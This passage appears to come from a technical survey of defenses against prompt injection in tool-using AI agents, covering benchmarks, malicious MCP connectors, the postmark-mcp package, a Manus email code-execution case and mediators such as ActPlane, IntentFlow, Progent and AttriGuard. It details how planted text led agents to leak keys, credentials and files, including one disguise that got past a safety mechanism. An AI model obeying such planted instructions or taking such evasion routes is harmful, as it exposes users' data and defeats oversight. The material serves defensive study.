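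The team then tested complete agents based on GPT-5.2 in the AgentDojo benchmark, with 96 user tasks, 108 new data injections and 935 existing instruction injections. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of trials across all the defenses, and in 0.2% with no added defense. Data injection succeeded in up to 50.0% of trials.

The comparison somewhat overstates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The instruction injections came from a 2024 benchmark, while the team wrote the data injections for this study. Newer instruction injections might have succeeded more often. The results still show that a defense can stop nearly all of the instruction injections tested and almost none of the data injections.

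The next table combines the team's verdict on each type of defense with the results of the system they used to test it.

| Type of defense | System tested | Data injection success | Verdict and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to separate instructions from data | GPT-5.2 with nothing added | 49.1% | Does not prevent it |
| Scanning text before the model reads it | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 50.0% | Does not prevent it |
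| Checking actions against the user's request | LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | 45.4% | Does not prevent it |
| Fixing a plan before reading any data | IsolateGPT | 40.7% | Does not prevent it |
| Using a separate model, without tools, to read untrusted text | CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | Does not prevent it |
| Restricting calls and arguments by policy | Progent | 22.2% | Can prevent it, but needs detailed policies |
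| Tracking where data came from | CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | Can prevent it, but needs detailed policies |
| Randomizing field names | The team's own version | 28.7% | Helps only with labelled fields |
| Removing punctuation | Not tested on agents | | Helps, but damages legitimate content |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 data injections, although it detected about a third of the instruction injections. The forged comment and forged review would pass a mediator like AlignmentCheck, which allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the planted data as the reason in only one of those 14, so the reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

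The separate reader and Progent had similar results, but Choi and colleagues classify the first as a failure and the second as a defense. They reason that better policies could close Progent's remaining gaps, whereas a separate reader will still extract the attacker's value and pass it on.

CaMeL's strict mode, which attaches provenance labels to data and also tracks the data's indirect influence, stopped every attack. However, the agent completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks in this mode, compared with 86.5% without added defenses. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% of attacks through, partly because a programming error dropped the labels when the second model extracted a value.

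Agents still completed 83.3% of benign tasks with randomized field names and 81.4% with Progent. Most attacks that succeeded despite randomization added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history. When the agent calculated a total, it included the false item without checking its field names.

### Instructions in tool descriptions

These experiments all assume that the connector is trustworthy. Choi and colleagues state this in their threat model, and Shaw excludes poisoned tool descriptions and compromised suppliers from his tests. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defense that checks a call's targets against values from trusted tools, also excludes cases where the tool provider itself supplies false values. These results therefore don't apply when the attacker runs the connector.

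When an MCP client connects to a server, it immediately adds the server's tool descriptions to the model's context. As Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains, requiring approval for each tool call therefore comes too late to keep out text planted in those descriptions. MCP keeps servers from communicating with one another, but a malicious server can get around this by giving the model instructions about another server's tools.

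Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated two such attacks on the coding tool Cursor. In the first, a server offered an addition tool whose description instructed the model to read the user's private login key and include it in a spare argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but did not display the full argument.

In the second, the user had also connected a trusted server for sending email. The addition tool's description contained an instruction to send every message to the attacker's address, and the agent followed it even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never had to call the malicious tool. The activity log listed only the trusted email tool, and the changed recipient appeared only in that tool's arguments.

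*Log-To-Leak* (2026) tests a less conspicuous version. The attacker's server offers a logging tool, and the attacker uses the tool's description to instruct the agent to call it after finishing the user's task. The task still succeeds, and the attacker receives sensitive details of the conversation only if the agent writes them into a log entry and submits it.

All three attacks leave evidence in a tool call. A mediator could refuse an email to someone the user had not named, or a logging call that the task did not require. It could also stop the model from passing a login key to an addition tool, although the model might encode the key first. To do this, the mediator must not rely on the tool's description to determine what the tool needs. *SPA* (2026) therefore treats tool names and descriptions as a route of attack separate from tool results.

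A server can also change its description after the user approves it. Trail of Bits recommends recording each description on first use and alerting the user to any change.

### The postmark-mcp package

A malicious connector can steal data without influencing the model. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email from AI agents, was secretly copying each message to its developer. The package imitated software from Postmark, an email delivery service, and was available on npm, a public package registry. Postmark confirmed the account and said it had no connection with the package.

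The developer had copied Postmark's genuine code. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, added one line that blind-copied every message to the developer's address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also identifies 1.0.16 as the version in which the package became malicious. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this did not remove installed copies.

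The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and, guessing that a fifth were in use, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. Paubox, an email security vendor, reported 1,643 downloads in total.

Koi, which sells software for detecting malicious packages, and Postmark both stress that the developer built up trust over 15 harmless versions. But according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, the developer first uploaded the package on September 15, only two days before the malicious version. If so, users had little time to come to rely on it.

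Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to a customer. The model proposes a call with the customer's address and the correct text, and the mediator rightly approves it. The connector then adds the hidden recipient, which was not in the call the mediator checked, and passes the message to Postmark with the user's own credentials. Postmark accepts the message and the connector reports success, so the agent has no sign of a problem.

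### Pinning, signatures and checks at the service

With version pinning, the client accepts only one particular release of a connector, identified by its version number and a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents). A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line through an automatic update. Pinning would not have protected someone who first installed the package on September 17, because they would have pinned the malicious version.

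A hash also detects changes only in the material it covers. Invariant Labs suggests checking a hash of the tool description, which would detect changed instructions. But a developer can add a hidden recipient to the code without altering the description, and if the server runs on someone else's computer, the client can't inspect the code. Pinning also delays security fixes, including any for the flaw in lockdown mode, until someone reviews and approves the new version.

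The publisher of a signed server signs each release with a private key, and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key. This shows that the release came from the holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since. Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so a client that required Postmark's signature would have rejected the package. A client that accepted any valid signature could have installed it, because the developer could have signed it with his own key. Signatures also do not protect clients if a genuine publisher becomes malicious or loses control of the key.

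Neither method examines what the connector does with a call. The receiving service can examine this because it gets the final request. Postmark's servers received the hidden address along with the intended one, which is why Postmark and Koi advised users to search their email logs. A service could also act before delivery by limiting each token to approved recipients or refusing blind copies. An organization could place a second mediator between the connector and the service to compare the outgoing message with the call the first mediator approved.

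Since August 2025, the version of the MCP server that GitHub hosts has scanned the inputs to calls involving public repositories and blocked any that contain an exposed secret (GitHub, 2025). The user can override the block. This check helps against planted instructions for an agent to paste in a password or access key. It probably wouldn't have stopped the 2025 leak, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't have a format that a credential scanner would recognize.

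A malicious connector could also avoid the service's checks by sending the intended message to Postmark and a separate copy directly to its developer. Preventing this requires limiting the connector's network access to Postmark alone. The limit has to be in place before installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that impersonated a Postgres database connector and sent information about the user's computer to an outside server as soon as it was installed, before any agent could have proposed a call.

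## An email that made the Manus agent run code

The attacks on GitHub used tool calls with fixed purposes, such as opening a pull request. Many agents can also run code, which can do almost anything the computer allows. Manus is a general-purpose agent that works on a cloud computer and can connect to a user's Gmail and other accounts. In 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported that researchers had sent an email whose contents Manus ran as a program.

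The researchers work at Salt Labs, part of Salt Security, which sells security products in this field. The details of the attack come from the company's own report.

### From the inbox to running code

Salt's first email contained a hidden instruction. When Manus checked the mailbox, it identified the instruction as malicious and told the user. But the researchers concluded that Manus had already begun to follow the instruction and had stopped only because a security mechanism recognized the action as dangerous. They then tried disguising the text so the mechanism would not recognize it.

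After several attempts, one disguise worked.

1. A user asked Manus to check the mail, and Manus read the disguised text.
2. Manus tried to decode the text, apparently so that it could display the contents.
3. Its method of decoding ran the text as code in Manus's server-side environment.
4. Manus warned the user about the suspicious content, but the code had already run.

The code was a basic statement whose output showed the researchers that it had run. TechRadar does not report any stolen data or criminal use of the technique. Salt reported the flaw through a bug bounty program and says the technique no longer works.

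A real attacker would have sent a more harmful program. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a profile of the product by the security vendor Adversa AI, describes Manus as running each task on a separate virtual machine with full administrative access, unrestricted networking and connections to services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Stripe and GitHub. Code on such a machine could probably reach the credentials for these services, or at least use the connections. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier demonstration that used planted text to obtain a password for remote access to Manus's environment.

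If Manus made a separate tool call to run the code, a mediator could have blocked it without interpreting the disguised text, because checking mail does not require running a program. Blocking all code would be too strict for many other tasks, since an agent may need code to open an attached spreadsheet or add up invoices. For those tasks, the mediator would have to evaluate the code itself.

### Checks before and after execution

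A blocking check holds an action until the check finishes. A parallel check starts at the same time as the action, so it can prevent harm only if it finishes first. Suppose a check takes half a second and a program needs a tenth of a second to send a file to an outside server. The parallel check raises its alert 0.4 seconds after the file has left. The blocking check prevents the transfer, but it adds ten seconds to a task with 20 consecutive tool calls.

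OpenAI gives developers this choice for checks on an agent's input. It recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks when a fast response matters more than avoiding wasted work. A parallel check may therefore cancel a run after the agent has used its tools. OpenAI also offers checks that run before and after each tool. Only a check that runs before the tool can reject the call, although one that runs afterward could still keep a harmful result from the model.

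A late alert still lets the user change a password, restore a deleted file or disconnect an account before the attacker does more, but the user cannot recall data that has reached the attacker's server. There may also be no alert. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that once planted text has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized API call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, despite the delay, and suggests using a small, fast model to classify them.

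A check that seems to come first can also happen too late. When a programmer opened a downloaded project, Claude Code read the project's settings before it prompted the programmer to confirm that they trusted the folder. Those settings could contain a startup command, so an attacker's command could run before the prompt appeared. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by not reading a project's settings until the user had agreed to trust the folder.

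### What a code call hides

A mediator can read the recipient in a call to send an email, but a call to run a script may contain only the script's name. Straiker's *CyberCartel uses Grok, Kimi, & Claude models to attack LATAM banks*, another security vendor's account, describes an approval screen that showed a script's name and location but none of its contents. The script uploaded certificates and keys to an outside server, which the user could learn only from the agent's summary afterwards.

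Showing the whole script would help, but the script might load a second file, download more code or choose a server based on data it reads while running. It might also open many files, start other programs and call APIs with any credentials it finds, and the mediator receives only one tool call for all of this.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much tool-call checks miss. It took 38 rules from the instructions that real software projects give to coding agents, such as running the tests before committing a change. For each rule, a coding agent produced three violations. The first broke the rule directly through a tool call, the second through a script, and the third by placing the forbidden action in another file behind a harmless-looking command.

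Three systems that checked tool calls handled the direct violations about as well as ActPlane, which works in the operating system, but they handled almost none of the violations hidden in another file.

### Rules in the operating system

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. ActPlane puts its checks in the kernel using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs there. The checks cover the agent and every process it starts.

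Each rule specifies a source, an operation and a response. For example, a rule might forbid any process that has read a file of passwords from connecting to the network. When a process reads the file, ActPlane labels the process, and the label passes to any programs the process starts and any files it writes. ActPlane can refuse later connections by any process that carries the label, even if no tool call mentions the password file.

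The "block" response refuses an operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process afterward, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. Zheng and colleagues had a language model translate 607 project rules into ActPlane's format. Of the resulting clauses, 66% only notified the agent, 29% blocked and 5% killed. Most of these rules were guidance for programming work, and an operator worried about theft would need far more blocking.

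The operator loads safety rules before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself but can't weaken the operator's, which helps meet the requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. However, the design does not protect against an attacker who gains the privilege to control eBPF programs, which full administrative access normally includes. For the rules to hold on a machine like the one Adversa AI describes, the agent would need less access, or the monitor would have to run outside the virtual machine.

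The next table gives the results for all 190 runs, including two for each rule in which the agent came close to breaking the rule but didn't. A language model judged the outcomes and counted a violation as corrected if the agent complied within five more steps, so the score does not measure how many harmful effects ActPlane prevented.

| System | What it checks | Violations corrected (of 114) | Permitted runs disrupted (of 76) |
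|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | Tool calls | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching | Tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | Tool calls and the data passing between them | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel operations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | Kernel operations | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's advantage depended heavily on telling the agent which rule it had broken and what to do instead. Without these explanations, ActPlane detected a similar share of violations, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of them, compared with 97.7% when it received them. The explanations may also have led the agent to abandon permitted work, since ActPlane disrupted 18 permitted runs with explanations and only one without. Zheng and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 18 disruptions to overly broad rules.

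They also let the translation model revise the rules once after seeing the violations it had missed, which raised detection from 77.2% to 94.7%. The second test reused those missed cases, so the detection rate might be lower on new violations.

A separate test used 361 workplace and personal tasks that required an unsafe side effect, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the agent in 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without enforcement.

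For this test, a language model wrote the rules for each task from its description before the agent started, and the description often named the dangerous file or command. In the Manus case, the user only asked the agent to check mail, so a model writing rules from that request would have had no information about the attacker's plan. A general rule against running code from email might have helped, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that situation.

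The delay was small. With 32 active rules, replaying an agent's recorded actions took 1.9% longer. Building the Linux kernel, a much heavier test of file and process operations, took 6.5% longer, and the overhead stayed below 8.4% with 100 rules. No rule took effect in these runs, so the measurements exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

### Network limits and credential brokers

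A network allowlist limits which servers code can contact. Claude Code's sandbox, an isolated area where the agent runs commands, blocks network access by default and lets the agent write files only in the project's workspace.

These limits still work when the user unknowingly gives the harmful instruction. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, but it also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. As with SearchLeak, comparing the action with the user's request would not have exposed the attack. A file rule could have stopped Claude from reading the credentials, and a network rule could have blocked the transfer.

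An allowlist is less useful when an approved server accepts uploads from anyone. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that must be able to contact Anthropic's own API. Outside researchers placed a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account in the user's workspace. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The network check allowed the transfer because the address was on its list. Copilot's content security policy had allowed the request to Teams in EchoLeak for the same reason.

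Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with the machine's own session token, so a request with the attacker's key fails. Anthropic's servers could not do this check, because requests from Cowork looked the same as those from any other customer. The company now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address.

A credential broker holds the user's credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to approved requests. Anthropic uses one for its agent in Slack. Each conversation thread has its own sandbox with no stored credentials, and a proxy outside it adds the right credential to each outgoing request. Requests to GitHub take a different route.

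If Manus had used such a broker, malicious code could not have sent a Gmail token to an attacker for later use. But the code could still have sent requests to Gmail through the broker during the session, and the broker would have added a valid credential to harmful requests unless it also checked what each request would do. A broker therefore works best with tokens of limited scope, such as those that restrict an agent to one GitHub repository.

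Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies often run security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers, but it can't monitor those running inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Plans in place of free code

Another way to deal with opaque code is to give the agent a language too simple to hide much in. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system for personal assistants. The model writes a plan in which each instruction is either a tool call or a choice between two next steps. A small interpreter runs the plan and checks every transfer of private data.

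Suppose the user asks the assistant to email a file to Alice.

1. The interpreter reads the file and labels its contents with the file's location.
2. It looks up Alice's address by name in a private database. The model writes the plan without receiving the address.
3. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks whether the user has allowed this file's contents to go to Alice. If there is no saved decision, it asks the user.
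4. It sends the email if the user has allowed it. Otherwise, the call returns an error and the plan continues, so an outsider can't learn private information by noticing that the plan stopped.

The plan language has no instruction for running arbitrary code, so the Manus email would have remained text unless a connected tool could itself execute programs. But Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for tools with well-defined functions and do not offer it for coding agents, whose improvised scripts are much harder to analyse.

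The team tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none made GAAP disclose private data without permission. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded on some tasks when a second language model judged the calls, and five succeeded against Conseca, which has an isolated model write a policy for each tool call. The team assembled the tasks and attacks itself, so this was not an independent test. The design is stronger evidence, because the interpreter applies the user's permissions whatever the model writes.

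GAAP slows an agent much more than ActPlane does. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, GAAP averaged 188 seconds per task and cost $80.78 in total model fees, compared with 28 seconds and $28.25 for the unprotected agent. Nearly all of GAAP's time went on calls to the model, which has to write out branches of the plan that may never run. A version of GAAP that used ordinary Python took even longer, at 382 seconds.

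GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent and about 10% fewer AgentDyn tasks, which more often require a change of plan. These figures assume that the user approves every disclosure. One purchase failed because the plan ruled out repeating the checkout, presumably to avoid paying twice, but the shop responded to the first attempt by requiring a one-time code and a second attempt.

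### Harmful messages through permitted services

GAAP protects only the confidentiality of data, so planted text could still lead the agent to delete a file or cancel a booking, as long as no private information went to an unapproved recipient.

ActPlane has a similar gap for actions whose meaning the operating system cannot determine. The 28 unsafe tasks it failed to stop involved harmful messages, unsafe text inside files, and changes within another service, such as an upload or a database edit. In the last group, the model had written a suitable rule, but the agent reached the same result by a route that ActPlane did not monitor.

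Code from a malicious email could use the user's Gmail account to tell the finance department to pay a false invoice. The kernel would allow the connection because both the program and the server are permitted. The network allowlist would include Gmail because the user asked the agent to check mail there, and the broker would add the correct credential. GAAP's disclosure rules would not block the message either if it contained no private data.

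A read-only token would block this message, but it would also block any reply that the user wanted to send. An agent that is allowed to send replies needs a check on the recipient and text of each message, including messages sent by code.

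## Checking every argument of a tool call

An allowlist, one of the simplest mediators, limits an agent to the tools listed for a task. It can stop planted text from making the agent send mail when the user asked only for a summary.

A list of allowed tools fails when the attacker needs the same tool as the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a message from an attacker gives a different account to pay. The list has to include the payment function, and the attacker's call differs from the correct one only in the recipient. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

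Average results can hide this weakness. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested a filter that gives GPT-4o only the tools a task requires, which reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 47.7% to 6.8%. But most AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. In the version Li and colleagues used, 524 combinations of task and attack were of this type, and only 85 reused the user's tool. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built a benchmark of 200 attacks that all use the tool the user needs, and an allowlist stopped none of them.

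### Authorized values and allowed sources

Ameur and colleagues developed IntentFlow, a mediator that checks the arguments of each call as well as the tool. In their main example, a user tells an agent, "Send the Q3 summary to my manager". The agent could choose the wrong recipient in two ways:

- It retrieves a web page with a planted instruction to send the summary to an attacker, and the model copies the attacker's address.
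- Nobody plants anything, but the model picks the legal team's address from the company directory.

A mediator that checks only provenance blocks the attacker's address because it came from a web page, but accepts the legal team's address because it came from the company directory, a trusted source. The legal team's address is a trusted-but-unauthorized value. Such values can also come from outdated directories, old email threads or internal documents that an insider has altered.

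IntentFlow handles the request as follows.

1. A language model reads the request and writes an intent contract, a structured list of what the user authorized. A hand-written directory translates "my manager" into an email address.
2. The agent proposes a call, and IntentFlow looks up the role of each argument in a table.
3. It traces each value to a source, such as the user's request, an internal document or a document with planted text. Before comparing values, it converts look-alike characters and encoded text to a standard form.
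4. It reaches a decision on each argument and applies the strictest one to the whole call.

Authority-bearing arguments decide whom or what the call reaches. An email attachment counts as one because it determines which file the agent gives away.

| Tool | Authority-bearing arguments | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Recipient, attachment | Subject, body |
| Create a calendar event | Participants | Date, description |
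| Write a file | Path | Content |
| Query a database | Endpoint (the address of the service) | Query |

There are four possible decisions. "Allow" lets the call run, "sanitize" rewrites part of the content first, "confirm" asks the user, and "block" refuses the call.

For an argument a with value v, an intent contract I and a provenance policy P, the central rule is:

Safe(a, v) = IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) AND ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

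An authority-bearing argument must meet both conditions. The attacker's address meets neither, the legal team's meets only the second, and the manager's meets both. The rule for content is looser because the agent has to take a summary's text from documents.

The IntentFlow prototype treats almost any value that appears word for word in the request as authorized by the user, even if the user mentioned it for another purpose. For example, if a user asks the agent to copy figures from one file into another, a call that overwrites the first file would pass because the user named its path.

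Like the monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, IntentFlow ties its approval to the exact call. It hashes the tool name and arguments when it approves the call and again just before the tool runs, and it refuses the call if the two hashes differ. This check does not detect changes that the connector makes later, such as those made by postmark-mcp.

### IntentFlow's results

The main test paired each of the 200 attacks with a harmless version of the same task. All four systems in the table completed every harmless task.

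| Mediator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50.5% |
| User's intent only | 37.0% |
| IntentFlow, basic version | 24.0% |
| IntentFlow, hardened version | 12.0% |

The hardened version adds checks on database queries and a registry of known endpoints. It blocks any endpoint it can't match to the request. On a separate set of 50 harder benign tasks, it completed 46, the same number as provenance alone.

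The overall attack success rate of 12.0% depends on the mix of attacks. None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments or the 34 on database queries succeeded, but 24 of the 32 attacks on content fields did. The same mediator would have had a higher rate on a benchmark with a larger share of attacks on content fields.

Checking the user's intent provided most of the protection and was enough to stop the 126 attacks on recipients, participants, file paths and endpoints. The query checks stopped another 34, and provenance accounted for at most 16. Provenance might matter more if the model that writes the intent contract made mistakes about recipients or paths, but Ameur and colleagues did not measure this.

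Another test used 50 attacks with values that were trusted but unauthorized. Checking provenance alone stopped none, while IntentFlow stopped all 50 and completed all 50 benign tasks. A simplified version of CaMeL also stopped every attack but rejected 16 benign tasks, because it required each value to appear word for word in the request. It would reject the manager's address, since the user wrote only "my manager".

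The hardened version is much less useful when it can't identify an endpoint. In a test designed around such cases, it completed only 14 of 30 benign requests. Sending uncertain calls to the user raised this to 28 without letting any attack through, but the calculation assumes the user always answers correctly.

IntentFlow takes a median of 64 milliseconds per decision, excluding the time a model needs to write the intent contract.

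#### Limits of the evidence

In the main tests, Ameur and colleagues gave IntentFlow correct intent contracts and identified for it the documents that contained planted text. In ordinary use, it would have to work out both. When they had a model write the contracts for the 400 main tasks instead, none of IntentFlow's decisions changed. They do not treat this as proof that the contracts were accurate, because other parts of the system may have compensated for errors.

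The team also assigned the argument roles by hand for the four tools. In a separate test on 150 arguments from six outside connectors, software inferred the roles and missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments. A recipient field that the software misclassifies as content escapes the strict check. The result of 0 successes in 134 attacks therefore doesn't apply to a connector whose argument roles nobody has declared.

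People have to maintain the directories too. IntentFlow rejected five of 20 benign tasks adapted from AgentDojo because its registry listed a different address from the one in the task. It blocked all 20 attacks in that test. The simplified version of Progent, a rival system, blocked 19 and completed every benign task, because the legitimate addresses belonged to a small set of domains.

Comparisons with rival systems need caution because Ameur and colleagues rebuilt several of them as fixed checks, without the language models that the originals use. They do not claim that the results rank the systems.

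A live test with GPT-4o mini as the agent adds only a little evidence. The model proposed a call with the attacker's value in 17 of 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. The other 93 attacks did not test IntentFlow because the model did not propose such a call.

### Rules written for each task

IntentFlow compares argument values with a list of what the user wants. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead turns the task into rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that matches no rule.

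A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. But an agent often learns what a task requires only after starting it. In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email.

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack. The model proposes new rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message. These add permissions, so they need approval.
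3. After the agent finds the Slack name, the model limits messages to that recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. A recent email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox. If the model proposes a rule that allows this, the change again needs approval.

Progent uses an SMT solver, rather than the model, to decide which policy changes need approval. The solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

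The guarantee does not make the existing rules correct. If a rule already allows email to any company address, an agent can send the Q3 summary to the legal team without a policy change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depended on people writing correct and complete policies. It also warns that planted text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step addresses this second problem if the approver can recognize a harmful request.

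When Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can try another way to finish the task. Refusals can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that infers from a refusal that a protected file exists and reports this in a permitted email.

ToolFence also has a model write rules before the agent reads outside text, but its rules specify where each sensitive value must come from. There are three options:

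- The value must match one in the user's request or a trusted record.
- It must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool.
- The agent may choose it freely, because it doesn't affect authority.

If the user asks for one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay, ToolFence fixes the amount and recipient and allows only one payment. It also records how far the task has progressed. A payment to another account fails the value check, and a second payment to BillPay exceeds the limit. Ordinary software makes these checks using a mathematical model called a guarded colored Petri net, in which each permission is a token. A payment can go ahead only if a matching token is available, and completing the payment uses up that token.

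The initial rules may leave out a legitimate step. For example, they might not allow the agent to search a cloud drive when the user has asked it to reply to an email with a file from that drive. ToolFence then sends the proposed step to a separate model, which can approve a new permission for that task. The software still checks the arguments when the agent repeats the call.

The second option could still allow a trusted but unauthorized value. Suppose a rule requires the recipient to come from the company directory, and a search returns both the manager and the legal team. Either address would satisfy the rule as Li and colleagues describe it. A stricter rule could require the entry for the user's manager, but the directory would then have to record who the manager is.

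### A second model as judge

Precise rules are difficult to write for an open-ended request. Task Shield instead uses a language model to judge whether each action helps with something the user asked for. It first extracts the user's instructions, then looks for instructions in the agent's plans, tool calls and tool results.

The judge gives each later instruction e a score between 0 and 1 for its contribution to each user instruction t. Task Shield adds these scores:

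C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + …

Task Shield treats an instruction as out of line with the user's goals only if its total score is zero or below a small threshold. If a user asks for a meeting room, a call that checks which rooms are free gets a high score, although it books nothing. An instruction to email the guest list to a stranger should get zero. Task Shield blocks a tool call with a zero score and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

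Scoring allows useful intermediate steps, but it's less exact than comparing values. Jia and colleagues say that an email to Bob should fail if the user asked for one to Alice, but that depends on the judge giving no credit for sending the right message to the wrong person. In the Q3 example, a judge that didn't have the manager's address would also have no firm basis to reject the legal team's address.

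The judge also reads tool results, so planted text can reach it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the judge may be able to mislead it, and that weaker models may judge less well.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces that exposure by withholding raw outside content from the judge. The judge receives the user's request, the proposed call and a structured history with short summaries of earlier results. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the request, and whether the arguments match the people and things the user named. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call. AgentVisor then runs the revised call immediately, without repeating this review.

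Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. Limiting what the judge reads makes it harder to check a value that appears only in a document. For example, to check a payment to the recipient named in a bill, the judge needs a reliable summary that includes the recipient.

### Running the agent again

A judge can be persuaded by a plausible reason for a harmful action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether outside text caused the agent to propose a call. It gives the same model the same request and history of actions, but rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding. If the model no longer proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard treats the original call as a result of planted text and blocks it.

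The rewriting uses another language model and has three possible stages:

- It turns structured data and text that resembles a function call into ordinary sentences.
- It changes direct commands into statements, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
- It weakens claims that an action is necessary for the task.

The standard version uses the first two stages. AttriGuard then looks for a call to the same function in the second run. If the arguments match, the original call goes ahead. If only the function matches, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. This allows harmless differences, such as different wording of the same message.

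The underlying measure is the control effect of the outside text on a call c at step t:

CE_t(c) = log p_t(c) − log p_t⁰(c)

Here p_t(c) is the probability that the model proposes the call after reading the original text, and p_t⁰(c) is the probability when the text provides information but can't steer the agent. A large difference means the text caused the action. These probabilities aren't normally available for commercial models, so AttriGuard uses the second run as an approximation.

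AttriGuard runs the real task with the original text because rewriting can remove details the agent needs. In one test, an agent working only from rewritten text completed 61.8% of benign tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

The method targets text that steers the agent, so it may miss a wrong value that no such text caused. If the model mistakenly chooses the legal team's address from the directory in both runs, the call will pass. He and colleagues also exclude cases where the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, such as a request to complete every item on a list that an attacker can edit. An item the attacker adds needs no special influence over the agent, because the user has already asked for everything on the list.

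### Measured protection and cost

The next table shows the AgentDojo results reported in each system's own paper. The papers use different models and attacks, so small gaps between systems mean little.

| System | Model | Attack success without and with the system | Benign task success without and with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | Reported as maintained | Model calls to write and update rules; 6% of updates need approval |
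| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% | Takes 1.63 times as long |
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 47.7%, 2.1% | 69.1%, 73.2% | Model queries to extract and score instructions |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0.0% | 57.6%, 67.4% | Takes about 3 times as long |

Shi and colleagues configured Progent to accept every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user. The low attack rate therefore came from the rules that the model wrote, and does not show how well the approval step works. The first set of rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. However, Progent was less effective against Choi and colleagues' data injections, which suggests that rules good enough to stop planted commands may still accept forged values.

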